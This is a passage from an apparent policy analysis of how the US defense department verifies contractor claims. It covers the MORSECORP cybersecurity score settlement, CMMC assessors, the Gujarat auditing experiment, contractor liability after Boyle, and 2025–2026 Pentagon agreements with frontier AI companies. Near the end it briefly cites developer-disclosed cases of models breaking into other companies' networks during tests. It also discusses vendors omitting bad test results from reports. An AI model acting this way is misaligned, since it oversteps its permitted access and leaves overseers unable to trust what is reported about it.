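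A company that signed such a contract promised to have the controls in place, and the department mostly took its word. In 2019 the department's inspector general found that contractors were not implementing the controls consistently. Congress then told the department to develop a common framework for contractors' cybersecurity.

From November 30, 2020, two further clauses required companies to post a score in a department database. A company starts with 110 points and loses points for each missing control: five if the gap could let an intruder take over the network or steal defense information, three if its effect would be specific and confined, and one if its effect would be only limited or indirect. The possible deductions add up to 313, so the lowest possible score is −203.

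A score gives the department more information than a promise, because officials can use it to compare companies and track their progress. But most companies calculated their own scores, and reporting a low one meant admitting that they were not doing what their contracts required.

### The MORSECORP case

MORSECORP, a software company in Massachusetts with Army and Air Force contracts, scored itself 104 out of 110. Later, a consultant it had hired put the score at −142. The dates in the next table come from the Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2025) with the company.

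| Date | Event | Score in the department's database |
|---|---|---|
| January 21, 2021 | MORSECORP posts its first score | 104 |
| July 27, 2022 | The consultant reports a score of −142 | 104 |
| January 19, 2023 | An employee files a whistleblower lawsuit | 104 |
| March 9, 2023 | The government serves a subpoena | 104 |
| June 15, 2023 | MORSECORP posts a score from an outside assessor | 57 |
| October 2023 | MORSECORP posts a new outside score | 82 |
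| May 2024 | MORSECORP posts a new outside score | 110 |

A score of 104 means a company has lost six points, so it can be missing at most six controls. The consultant found that MORSECORP had fully implemented only about 22% of the controls, which leaves roughly 86 missing or incomplete. The company corrected its score almost eleven months after learning this and three months after the subpoena.

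MORSECORP agreed to pay $4.6 million, including $2.3 million in restitution, plus interest. The Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*, the press release announcing the settlement, lists other failings that the company admitted. For more than four years, it used an outside email host without making sure that the host met the required security standard. It also had no complete written security plan for its systems until the day it posted its first score.

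The company denies wrongdoing. It told SecurityWeek that it had settled to avoid the expense of a lawsuit and that nobody had breached the government's data. In the settlement, the company did not admit knowing that its first score was false. An honest mistake might explain the score of 104, but the company's months of silence after the consultant's report are harder to explain that way.

One case cannot show how common inflated scores are, especially one that came to light through a complaint. More recent evidence comes mainly from industry surveys. Poireault (2026), in *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*, reported that contractors doubted their own scores even as the scores reached a record high. Kovacs (2026), in *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind*, described surveys by Kiteworks and CyberSheath. Both companies sell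 security products or services to contractors, so they benefit when contractors worry. The department could better estimate how common inflated scores are by rechecking a random sample.

### How the False Claims Act works

The MORSECORP whistleblower sued under the False Claims Act, which Congress passed in 1863 after suppliers cheated the Union Army. The act applies to anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for government money, such as a bill for work that did not meet the contract's security terms. "Knowingly" includes deliberately avoiding the truth and recklessly disregarding it, but not honest mistakes. A company that loses in court owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. Companies usually settle for less, as MORSECORP did when it paid double the restitution amount.

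Unlike a warranty, the act does not require the product to fail. The law firm Foley points out in *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration* that the settlement mentions no theft of protected information. The government needed evidence that the company had not done what it was billing for, but did not have to show that anyone had stolen information. This makes the act unusually well suited to credence goods, because the buyer may never see the failure but can sometimes prove that the seller lied.

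A large payment also helps deter lies that are hard to detect. Suppose skipping the controls saves a company $500,000 (a made-up figure). If a company that is caught only has to repay that amount, it comes out ahead on average unless detection is certain. If it has to pay $4.6 million, it comes out ahead on average only when the chance of getting caught is below about 11%.

Even an 11% chance may be more than the department can achieve alone, so the act rewards insiders who come forward. A private person can sue on the government's behalf and file the complaint under seal, so the Justice Department sees it but the company does not. The department then investigates and decides whether to take part. If the case succeeds, the insider gets 15% to 30% of the money recovered, according to *Our Successes*, a page by Whistleblower Law Collaborative, the law firm that represented the MORSECORP whistleblower.

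He was Kevin Berich, the company's head of security. Foley reports that he alleged MORSECORP did not use multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in, and that employees sent controlled information from personal devices. A contracting officer could not have learned any of this from the score of 104, but Berich saw it at work. He received 18.5% of the settlement, or $851,000, and the company paid almost $200,000 more for his legal costs.

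Insiders are even more valuable when the buyer wants to know about a Potemkin attribute, which no outsider can find by examining the product. An engineer at an AI company would know if the company had stopped a test campaign halfway or left a bad result out of its report. The government could learn this from the engineer without placing an inspector at the company, and it would pay a reward only if the information led to a recovery.

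But a system that depends on insiders catches only the frauds that someone chooses to report. Berich described his decision as a last resort, and his lawyers mention the professional risks of reporting. In a small firm, the only person who understands the security may also be the one who calculated the score. The process is also slow. Berich's case took 26 months from complaint to settlement.

The act may also discourage companies from looking for problems, as liability for negligence can. The consultant's report became some of the best evidence against MORSECORP, and a company that never hired a consultant would have left less evidence. Such a company might still lose, because the act covers deliberate ignorance, but the government would have to prove that the company was avoiding the truth.

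### The plan for outside assessors

The department developed the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check whether companies had the security controls they claimed. It launched the program in 2020, simplified it in 2021 after complaints about its cost and complexity, and formally established it in October 2024. The requirements began appearing in contracts on November 10, 2025, almost six years after Congress asked for a framework.

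CMMC has three levels, and officials choose one for each contract according to the information the company will handle.

| Level | Information | Requirements | Original plan for assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information, such as unpublished details of an order | 15 | By the company, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | By an outside assessor every three years, or by the company if the information is not defense-related |
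| 3 | Controlled information that is critical and needs extra protection | 134 | By government assessors, every three years |

At every level, the company must also affirm each year that it still meets the requirements. A false affirmation could lead to a case under the False Claims Act. At Level 2, a company with a few gaps can get conditional status if it scores at least 88, but it must close the gaps within 180 days.

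The department planned to introduce the levels over three years. In the first phase, it would mostly ask for self-assessments. In the second, due to begin on November 10, 2026, it would require certificates from outside assessors for many Level 2 contracts.

The outside assessors work for private firms. The department's own assessors check each firm's security before the Cyber AB, a private body that runs the system under contract to the department, authorizes it. By December 2025 there were 92 authorized firms and 633 certified assessors. Host (2026), in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates*, quoted experts who thought the department needed thousands of third-party assessors, not around 100. If a tenth of the 200,000 suppliers had needed an outside assessment every three years, each firm would have had to complete about 72 a year.

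GAO warned in March 2026 that the department had no documented plan for a shortage of assessors. Officials replied that they could waive the requirement if necessary. But GAO pointed out that waivers would not fix the shortage, and that frequent waivers could defeat the purpose of the program. By contrast, waivers for the military's weapons warranties were too hard to get.

### Why the department stopped

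Small businesses make up about three-quarters of the department's suppliers, and they objected most strongly to the cost. In 2021 the department estimated that an assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on the type. A company that paid the highest price every three years would spend about $39,000 a year. That is 8% of revenue for a company with $500,000 a year in defense work, but less than 0.1% for one with $50 million.

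A certificate is supposed to protect careful companies from cheaper, careless rivals, but at this cost it may drive careful small companies out of the market too. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) reports an estimated cost to small businesses of more than $7 billion and cites government research suggesting that the second phase would drive many businesses out of defense work. The Coalition (2026), a contractors' trade association, supported the suspension and argued that the shortage of assessors was driving up prices.

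The department suspended the second phase on July 13, 2026, and set up a task force to review the program. It kept the self-assessments but dropped the planned third-party certificates (Wakeman 2026, *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review*). A memorandum told program managers that there would be no new requirements for outside assessments at Level 2, according to *DoW Review Pauses Parts of the CMMC Program*, by the law firm Taft. Another law firm, Troutman (2026), told contractors to expect the department to also remove such requirements from existing contracts and solicitations.

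In the review, the department asked companies for their views, including on how to make better use of self-attestation, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the federal government. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* reports that the department received more than 1,100 responses and that over half supported the pause. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, said that "compliance doesn't equal security" and criticized the assessments for checking a company's security at a single moment.

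Assessors asked how the department would now prove that contractors were following the rules. The Cyber AB told the review that self-assessment had already failed and that nothing could replace outside verification. It has an obvious interest in the answer, as contractors do in avoiding the cost, but the inspector general's findings and the MORSECORP case support its point about self-assessment. Davies is also right that a certificate can be out of date within months, but that is a reason to check more often, and self-assessments have the same weakness.

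As of December 2026, the program remains in its first phase, in which the department may require only self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2, according to *About CMMC* from the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department). Companies must still protect controlled information under the original contract clause. In late October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps to fix the program's problems.

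Companies still post scores and sign yearly affirmations, and the department says it will carry out "select government-led assessments" during the pause, so it is not relying entirely on promises. If it chose those companies at random and published the results, it would learn how far self-reported scores exceed the real ones and give every company some reason to report honestly, for much less than the cost of assessing them all.

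### Who pays the assessor

Under the suspended plan, a contractor would have chosen its assessor from an online marketplace and paid for the assessment. An assessor with a reputation for strictness might therefore have lost business to a lenient one. The same arrangement is common in financial auditing, credit rating and food safety. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested the effects of changing it.

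They worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting plants had to hire a private auditor every year. The system had strong safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, limited each team to 15 plants a year, stopped an audit firm from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could bar auditors who filed false reports. But a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000 rupees, and plants paid an average of about 24,000 (roughly $480) for an audit. At that price, many auditors could not have taken all the required measurements.

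The experiment covered 473 plants in two industrial regions during 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly assigned about half to a reformed system and left the others under the usual one.

| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid the auditor | The plant | A central fund |
| Average fee | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
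| Rechecks | None that affected the auditor's pay | A random 20% of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year |

Engineering colleges did the rechecks by measuring the same pollutants at the same places, typically ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, the researchers paid the most accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

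Under the usual system, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under it, presumably because a plant that looked extremely clean might have attracted attention. The reforms cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the reformed one, so the improvement came from the incentives and not from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

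About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed system, and the dirtiest plants improved most. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to lose from an honest report. If the regulator had ignored the reports, better auditing would probably have achieved much less.

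The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of each. They argue that the changes depend on each other. Higher pay without rechecks would not stop a plant from bribing its auditor, and rechecks would be less effective if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to find customers. Other evidence in the study suggests that the accuracy bonus helped. The researchers also caution that the results may not apply to other industries.

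Even so, the study is a warning about relying on accreditation, which was a large part of CMMC's protection. The program checks assessors' qualifications, enforces a code of conduct and bars assessors from certifying a company they helped prepare. These rules should keep out incompetent assessors and prevent the clearest conflicts of interest. But Gujarat had similar rules, and they did not stop auditors from pleasing the plants that paid them. CMMC assessors also depend on income from the contractors they assess, so their work is not fully independent verification.

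The shortage of assessors may have reduced this problem, because a firm with a long waiting list can easily replace a client it loses. Training thousands more assessors would cut waiting times and prices, but it would also make them compete for clients. In Gujarat, similar competition had pushed the price of an audit below the cost of doing one.

The department could borrow most of the Gujarat design. It could assign assessors at random, pay them a fixed fee from a common fund, and have its own assessors repeat one assessment in five. An assessor that falsified one report would have an 80% chance of escaping a recheck, but one that falsified ten would have only an 11% chance of escaping a recheck on all of them. Contractors could still pay for the fund through a standard charge, as long as the money did not depend on an assessor's findings.

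A company that tests AI models faces the same conflict if the models' developers choose and pay it. Government testers would not depend on developers for business, though they may have other reasons to be lenient with them.

### No agreed list of controls for AI safety

Outside assessors can check cybersecurity because they have a list of 110 controls. Two competent assessors who visit the same company should usually agree on whether it uses multi-factor authentication, and a third can check their work. AI safety has no agreed equivalent. An assessor could confirm that an AI vendor protects its model from theft or keeps its test records, but would have no accepted standard for how long the vendor should search for rare failures or how many it may leave unfixed.

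Even a good list leaves gaps. Davies complained that CMMC concentrates on protecting data and does not cover factory machinery, which an attacker could shut down. A company could pass every check and still be unable to deliver. A list for AI safety could have similar gaps, and vendors would have little reason to do safety work it left out.

Lists of security requirements also go out of date. NIST published a new version of SP 800-171 in May 2024, but CMMC still uses the previous one. Officials at The Cyber AB and its training arm told GAO they could need up to a year to update training and exams after the department settles the new rules. An AI vendor may release several models in that time, each with new abilities and ways to fail.

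The False Claims Act requires less agreement than a certificate because it works with any statement specific enough to be false. If a vendor tells the department only that its model is "safe", an engineer who knows about a skipped test may have no case. But if the vendor periodically certifies that it has run ten named tests on the current version and reported every result, the engineer can show that the statement is false, though the department would still have to choose the right tests.

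## When a defense contractor must pay for harm: Boyle v. United Technologies

The False Claims Act makes a vendor pay for lying, but a vendor can sell the government a dangerous product without lying. The government could instead make the vendor pay for the harm, which is closer to the liability that worked so well in the 2011 experiment. But defense contractors escape much of this liability, because courts block some lawsuits by injured people and standard contract clauses rule out many of the government's own claims. Courts protect a contractor only if it warned the government of the dangers it knew about, which matters a great deal to a buyer that cannot see quality.

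### The helicopter crash

On April 27, 1983, a Marine Corps helicopter crashed off Virginia Beach during a training exercise. The copilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but drowned because he could not get out. His father sued Sikorsky, the division of United Technologies that had built the helicopter. He argued that the escape hatch was useless underwater because it opened outward, against the pressure of the water, and that other equipment obstructed the handle. A jury awarded him $725,000, but an appeals court overturned the award.

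In the Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988), five justices to four ruled that a contractor is not liable under state law for a design defect in military equipment if:

- the government approved "reasonably precise specifications";
- the equipment conformed to them;
- the supplier warned the government about dangers that the supplier knew of and the government did not.

Lawyers call this the government contractor defense. The justices sent the case back for the appeals court to clarify whether a reasonable jury could have found that Sikorsky failed to meet the conditions.

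No statute created the defense. The majority reasoned from a law that lets people sue the federal government for its employees' negligence, but not for their policy choices. Choosing a military design can involve trading some safety for combat effectiveness, and the majority did not want juries to second-guess that choice in lawsuits against contractors. It also expected contractors to raise their prices to cover such lawsuits, so the government would end up paying.

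### Why the supplier has to warn

The majority added the duty to warn because contractors would otherwise have a reason to hide dangers they knew about. A contractor might lose the contract if it disclosed a danger, but it would face no liability if it stayed silent. Without the duty to warn, a rule meant to protect officials' decisions would have kept from them the facts they needed to decide.

Under this duty, a contractor that hides a danger loses the defense, but the duty covers only dangers the contractor knows about. The next table shows the result for a contractor that meets the other two conditions.

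| What the contractor does | Could the danger cost it the sale? | Could it have to pay injured people? |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the danger and warns the government | Yes | No |
| Finds the danger and keeps quiet | No | Yes |
| Never looks for the danger | No | No |

A contractor that thinks only about lawsuits and the next sale does best by not looking for flaws. Polinsky and Shavell found a similar problem with duties to disclose, and here too the chance to fix a flaw early makes the problem less severe.

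Boyle's father had asked the Supreme Court for a stricter rule, which another appeals court had adopted. Under that rule, a contractor with a significant role in the design could use the defense only if it had warned the government of the risks and of alternative designs it reasonably knew about, and the government had clearly told it to go ahead. The majority thought this would discourage contractors from helping with designs, since they could be held liable unless they identified every defect.

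### The dissent

In his dissent, Justice William Brennan assumed for the sake of argument that any competent engineer would have noticed the defect in the hatch. Under the majority's rule, he wrote, the contractor would still not be liable if it missed the defect and an official approved the plans. The approval might be a "rubber stamp" from an officer who, like most buyers of a credence good, lacks the expertise to find the defect.

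Brennan also doubted that lawsuits would cost the government money overall. The threat of damages encourages companies to prevent injuries when prevention costs less than the injury would, so the government might save more from fewer accidents than it paid in higher prices. He pointed out that Congress had considered several bills to limit contractors' liability and passed none. Justice John Paul Stevens, in a separate dissent, also thought Congress should decide the question.

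The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2022) argued in a brief in another lawsuit that companies that follow their contracts should not fear lawsuits from people who merely disagree with the government's safety assessments. This argument is persuasive when the government actually assessed safety, but much less so when an official signed a drawing without noticing the hatch.

### Firefighting foam and the duty to warn

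The largest test of the duty so far concerns a foam for putting out fuel fires. The Navy issued a specification for the foam in 1969, and 3M and other companies met it using PFAS, a family of chemicals that break down very slowly. The foam contaminated water around military bases, and more than 10,000 lawsuits followed. *PFAS and the Government Contractor Defense* (Kanner, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence, though its authors' law firm represents plaintiffs.

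In 1975 two outside toxicologists found an unidentified fluorine compound in human blood, and 3M claimed ignorance. In 1976 one of its scientists reported internally that the compound closely resembled PFOS, a chemical that only 3M made. According to Kanner and colleagues, the company first gave the Environmental Protection Agency evidence of the build-up in blood in 1998. In the meantime it had advertised the foam as "environmentally neutral".

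The manufacturers replied that an earlier warning would have changed nothing. The military had kept using the foam after an Air Force study found some toxicity in 1982, and again after 3M shared much of its research in 2000.

In September 2022 Judge Richard Gergel refused to grant the manufacturers the defense before trial. *Litigation Update* (Naughton, 2022), a memo from a plaintiffs' lawyer, quotes the order at length. The judge left a jury to decide whether 3M's delay had kept the government buying the foam and whether its late disclosures had breached the duty to warn. He also ruled that the specification was not precise enough, because hundreds of chemicals could have met it. According to a summary on the legal news site JD Supra, the manufacturers had also treated their products as proprietary and had no meaningful discussion with the government about developing them.

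The judge's remarks at the hearing suggest that partial disclosure may not be enough. According to the National Law Review, he thought some manufacturers had given regulators only "pieces of the puzzle".

3M then agreed to pay about $12 billion to public water systems, so no jury decided whether it had failed to warn. Much of the evidence became public only because the state of Minnesota had earlier sued 3M and forced it to hand over internal documents. Lawsuits can reveal what a seller knew, which few other remedies do, but in this case it took decades.

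### What the government agrees not to claim

The contractor defense applies to lawsuits by people outside the contract. The contract mostly determines what the government can recover for its own losses, and the government often gives up a large part of that recovery in advance.

For expensive equipment, officials use a standard clause, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Limitation of Liability-High-Value Items* (1997). The contractor does not have to pay if a defect causes loss of or damage to government property after the government has accepted the equipment. For example, if a $300,000 flight computer fails after acceptance and destroys a $90 million aircraft, the contractor may still have to repair or replace the computer, or pay what that would have cost, but it owes nothing for the aircraft.

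The contractor loses this protection if the defect results from willful misconduct or bad faith by its senior managers. It is also liable up to the amount of any insurance it has for such losses. A contractor without insurance otherwise owes nothing, so the clause gives it little reason to buy any.

An AI model is more likely to count as a commercial product. Unless an express warranty provides otherwise, the standard clause for such products has long excluded consequential damages, which are losses that a defect causes beyond the cost of the product itself. If a faulty model sent a convoy down the wrong road, the lost trucks would normally be consequential damage, and the department could hope to recover at most part of its license fee.

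Even after acceptance, the government generally keeps its rights over fraud, gross mistakes and latent defects, which a reasonable inspection would have missed. A standard warranty clause in the Code of Federal Regulations (1998) expressly preserved those rights. The exception for latent defects is useful for a credence good only if the government can discover the defect and show that it existed at delivery. This would be hard with a model that the vendor has updated several times since.

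The government can also promise to pay a contractor's losses from the most dangerous work. Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, allows it to indemnify contractors against "unusually hazardous or nuclear risks" beyond what their insurance covers, including claims by injured outsiders. Without this protection, companies might refuse to make products such as missile fuel. But an indemnified contractor pays nothing for a covered accident, even one caused by its own carelessness, unless its top officials acted in bad faith or committed willful misconduct.

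The government accepts these terms to save money. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, it "will generally act as a self-insurer" for damage to its property after acceptance. As Kuenne and colleagues argued about warranties, it can bear such risks more cheaply than a contractor. It keeps its claim against the contractor when doing so would not raise the price, according to SamSearch's *FAR 46.803* (2026), a summary of the rule. This policy is sensible if liability only decides who pays for an accident. If liability also prevents accidents, as Brennan argued, the lower price may not be worth the additional accidents.

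### When the threat of paying deters

Let *s* be the cost of some safety work, and suppose that skipping it raises the chance of a serious failure by *a*. Let *q* be the chance that someone detects the failure and traces it to the vendor, and *D* the damages the vendor would then actually pay. A vendor that cares only about money skips the work if

*s* > *a* × *q* × *D*

In a hypothetical case, the safety work costs $20 million, skipping it adds 2 percentage points to the chance of a serious failure, and one in four failures is traced to the vendor. Skipping the work costs the vendor an average of 0.5% of the penalty *D*, so *D* must reach $4 billion before the work pays for itself. If the contract is worth $200 million and the worst penalty is a full refund, the vendor saves $20 million by skipping the work and loses an average of $1 million in penalties.

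The damages needed fall quickly when failures are easier to trace or the safety work prevents more of them.

| Added chance of failure | One failure in four traced | Half traced | All traced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $4 billion | $2 billion | $1 billion |
| 10% | $800 million | $400 million | $200 million |

A full refund is barely enough in the bottom right corner and falls short everywhere else. Doubling the share of failures that investigators can trace has the same effect as doubling the damages, and is probably easier. A defense office may therefore gain more from keeping good records of what its models produced than from negotiating a tougher clause that it can seldom use.

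The public would want the vendor to do this work if a failure would cause more than $1 billion in harm, since 2% of $1 billion is $20 million. But a vendor that pays for exactly the harm it causes, and only when caught, will do the work only if the harm exceeds $4 billion. Closing the gap would take damages of four times the harm, which is more than the triple damages available under the False Claims Act.

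The legal protections widen the gap. If courts accepted the contractor defense in half of cases, the vendor would need to face $8 billion in damages instead of $4 billion. If the government had agreed to indemnify the vendor, no amount of damages would be enough.

Real vendors also worry about their reputations and future contracts, and many of their engineers care about safety for its own sake. The calculation shows only how little the threat of damages adds to those motives under ordinary contract terms.

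### Vendors that cannot pay

Economists call a company "judgment-proof" if the damages it might owe exceed its assets, since it cannot pay more than it has. In the example above, a start-up with $500 million and no insurance would risk only $2.5 million on average by skipping the $20 million of work, whether the failure did $1 billion or $1 trillion in harm. The largest AI developers could probably pay $4 billion, a third of what 3M agreed to pay, but a small reseller could not.

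The government could require vendors to carry insurance. The insurer would pay when the vendor could not, and it could charge careless vendors more. However, insurers find it as hard as defense offices do to tell which vendors are careless. If an insurer charges every vendor the same premium, vendors have less reason to take care, because the insurer pays for their accidents. Private insurers may also refuse to cover a disaster large enough to bankrupt them.

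Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that the government provide the insurance. Any developer training a model with more than a set amount of computing power would have to join the program and pay a fee for each training run based on its estimated risk. The US government already indemnifies nuclear power operators, but it set their fees by multiplying a plant's maximum power output by a fixed number, so taking extra care did not lower an operator's fee.

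A fee that reflected how careful a developer was would have a large advantage over damages, because the developer would pay before anything went wrong and nobody would have to trace a failure to its cause. If a failure would cause $1 billion in harm, spending $20 million on safety work that cut the risk by 2 percentage points would reduce an accurate fee by the same amount. But an accurate fee is hard to set because only insiders can see how much safety work a developer has done.

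Trout would estimate the risks by surveying experts, including the developers themselves. A scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum would reward answers that are more common than the respondents predicted. In theory, each respondent then does best by answering honestly, if most of the others do too. Developers would still have a motive to understate the risks to lower their fees. Trout suggests offering larger rewards for honesty, or ignoring a developer's own answers when setting its fee. But a developer might then exaggerate the risks of its rivals' models, and honest outsiders cannot report a skipped test they don't know about. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

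The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts instead award punitive damages for smaller accidents that suggest a developer was also risking a catastrophe too large to pay for. Trout objects that this might be unconstitutional, that courts would have to guess how closely the two risks are connected, and that developers might spend money on lawyers instead of safety. Neither plan could compensate victims of the very worst outcomes, such as human extinction.

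Government cover has a further drawback for military purchases, because taxpayers bear the loss when the department's own supplier causes the harm, just as they do when the government insures itself. Any gain in safety would have to come from the fee, and a vendor with few competitors could add much of the fee to its price.

### Does the defense cover a general-purpose model?

To use the contractor defense, an AI vendor would first have to show that the government had approved reasonably precise specifications. The government may not have approved any for a model that the vendor trained for all its customers. The Supreme Court gave the example of an official who orders stock helicopters by model number. If their hatches happen to open outward, the government has made no real choice about hatches, so the manufacturer cannot claim to have followed one. Buying an AI model by name from a price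 list seems much the same.

Adding performance targets to the contract might not help the vendor. The Navy's foam specification set performance criteria and left the manufacturers to choose among hundreds of chemicals. A contract that requires a certain benchmark score likewise leaves the vendor to choose the training data, the safeguards and the amount of testing.

The Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026) makes the defense look even narrower. In 2016 a Taliban operative set off a bomb at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, killing five people. He worked for a subcontractor of Fluor, which provided services at the base, and the Army found that Fluor had failed to supervise him properly. The justices voted six to three to let a wounded soldier's lawsuit proceed because the military had neither ordered nor authorized what Fluor did. The majority read *Boyle* as protecting a contractor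 only when the government told it to do what led to the lawsuit. It added that the defense would generally not apply to a stock model, or where the specifications did not mention the defect.

A vendor would have a better defense if the department had ordered a particular change. For example, if officials told it to remove a safeguard that stops a model from answering questions about explosives, and somebody was hurt as a result, the vendor would have been carrying out the government's choice. The military's request to OpenAI for "minimal refusal rates" is a less clear case, because it set a goal and seems to have left the method to the company.

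A vendor might also argue that the department approved the model by continuing to use it. The foam manufacturers tried this argument, and Naughton explains that it can work only if the government fully knew the risks. An AI vendor hoping to use this argument would therefore have a good reason to tell the department everything it knew.

Known dangers are harder to define for AI than for a hatch. Every vendor knows that its models sometimes invent sources, and so do its customers. But *Boyle* does not settle whether a company "knew" of a danger if an automated monitor recorded a rare failure and nobody read the record, or if one engineer suspected a problem and never tested for it. If other judges share Gergel's view of partial disclosure, a notice that the model "can make mistakes" will not count as a warning when the vendor has measured how often it makes a particular mistake and in what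 conditions. The foam cases also suggest that the duty to warn continues for as long as the government keeps buying, so a vendor that charges for access every month might have to report dangers it discovers long after the contract began.

People harmed in combat would face further obstacles. Soldiers generally cannot sue the government for injuries in service, so the vendor would be an obvious defendant. But if a model's faulty summary contributed to a mistaken strike, the vendor would argue that the commander made the decision. The majority in *Hencely* left some room for this argument. It said that the government's interest in running a war can block a lawsuit, if at all, only where the conduct at issue is reasonably the military's own. The three dissenting justices would have kept state courts out of any question closely tied to military decisions in a war zone. An AI vendor probably faces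 the greatest risk of liability after a training accident like the one that killed Boyle, where no combat decision comes between the defect and the death.

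## The Pentagon's contracts with frontier AI companies, 2025–2026

Courts and standard contract clauses give the government few ways to make an AI vendor pay for harm, so much depends on the terms the two sides negotiate. In July 2025 the Defense Department signed agreements with four frontier AI companies, which promised, among other things, to forecast the risks of their own products. By March 2026 the department had banned one of them, Anthropic, from military work after a dispute over what the military could use the company's model for. Anthropic argued in part that the model was not reliable enough.

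### What the 2025 agreements covered

The Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO, announced on July 14, 2025 that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI could each receive up to $200 million (CDAO 2025). Anthropic described its award as a two-year other transaction agreement for prototypes, so the parties wrote most of the terms themselves.

The public learned little about those terms until September 2026, when The Intercept published *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. The news outlet had sued for the records and received more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted.

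All four agreements provided for an exchange of information. The department could give the companies test datasets, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for using AI. The companies would brief officials on how their models performed, comment on the department's AI strategy and take part in simulated crises. The exchange could reduce vendors' uncertainty about how the military plans to use their models.

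As the project grew, the parties amended the agreements and added deliverables. The government redacted the descriptions of those deliverables, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality, so outsiders cannot tell whether the department bought test records or a right to inspect. A version of OpenAI's agreement dated February 27, 2026 has a section called "System Oversight" that the government redacted completely. The documents released for Google and xAI have no such section.

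### Vendors as forecasters of their own risks

The companies also agreed to provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which they would predict dangers their own products might pose. The reason given in the contracts was that frontier companies are skilled at such forecasts and know what is coming next, so they could help the department "avoid strategic surprise".

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report the risks of their own products. She wants independent assessments instead. She thinks the companies' forecasts have so far contained little evidence and favored risks that serve the companies' interests, such as an AI arms race.

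The theory of cheap talk supports Khlaaf. A vendor loses nothing by predicting that future models will be dangerously powerful, and the prediction may even help it sell the current one. But if it reports that the current model often invents sources, it may lose the sale. Vendors also know things that outsiders don't. Khlaaf questioned the companies' fitness for the task by citing cases, disclosed by OpenAI and Anthropic themselves, in which models had broken into other companies' networks during tests. The department could use vendors' forecasts to decide what independent testers should look for, without treating the forecasts as evidence that a model is safe.

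### The January 2026 memo

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy memo. Within 180 days, every contract for AI services had to allow "any lawful use", so a vendor could not forbid anything that the law permitted. The memo also told the department to choose models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman (2026), a procurement law scholar, quotes both instructions in *Military AI Policy by Contract* and thinks the second covers technical safeguards as well as contract terms, because a model that refuses a lawful request also limits the military.

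Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how reliably a model does what people intend.

### The break with Anthropic

Judge Rita Lin later recounted the history of the dispute in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms let them use it to analyze foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions, and the company dropped most of them but kept those two.

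Anthropic's reasons for the limits it proposed were partly technical. It told the department that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, given how grave a mistake could be, and warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wrote that the limits came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave". But Anthropic also made the policy argument that existing law does not address what AI makes possible in surveillance.

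On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude suppliers to protect its systems from sabotage or subversion. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make the company provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. Hegseth also told military contractors to end all business with Anthropic. The government's lawyers later conceded that his order to contractors had no legal basis.

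### Two courts and a "black box"

The department designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company had to sue in two courts.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| March 26 | District court in California | Blocks the measures against Anthropic for the time being |
| April 8 | Appeals court in Washington | Refuses to suspend the designation under the second law |
| August 27 | District court in California | Rules the measures unlawful, including the designation under the first law |
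| September 25 | Appeals court in Washington | Upholds the designation under the second law by two votes to one |

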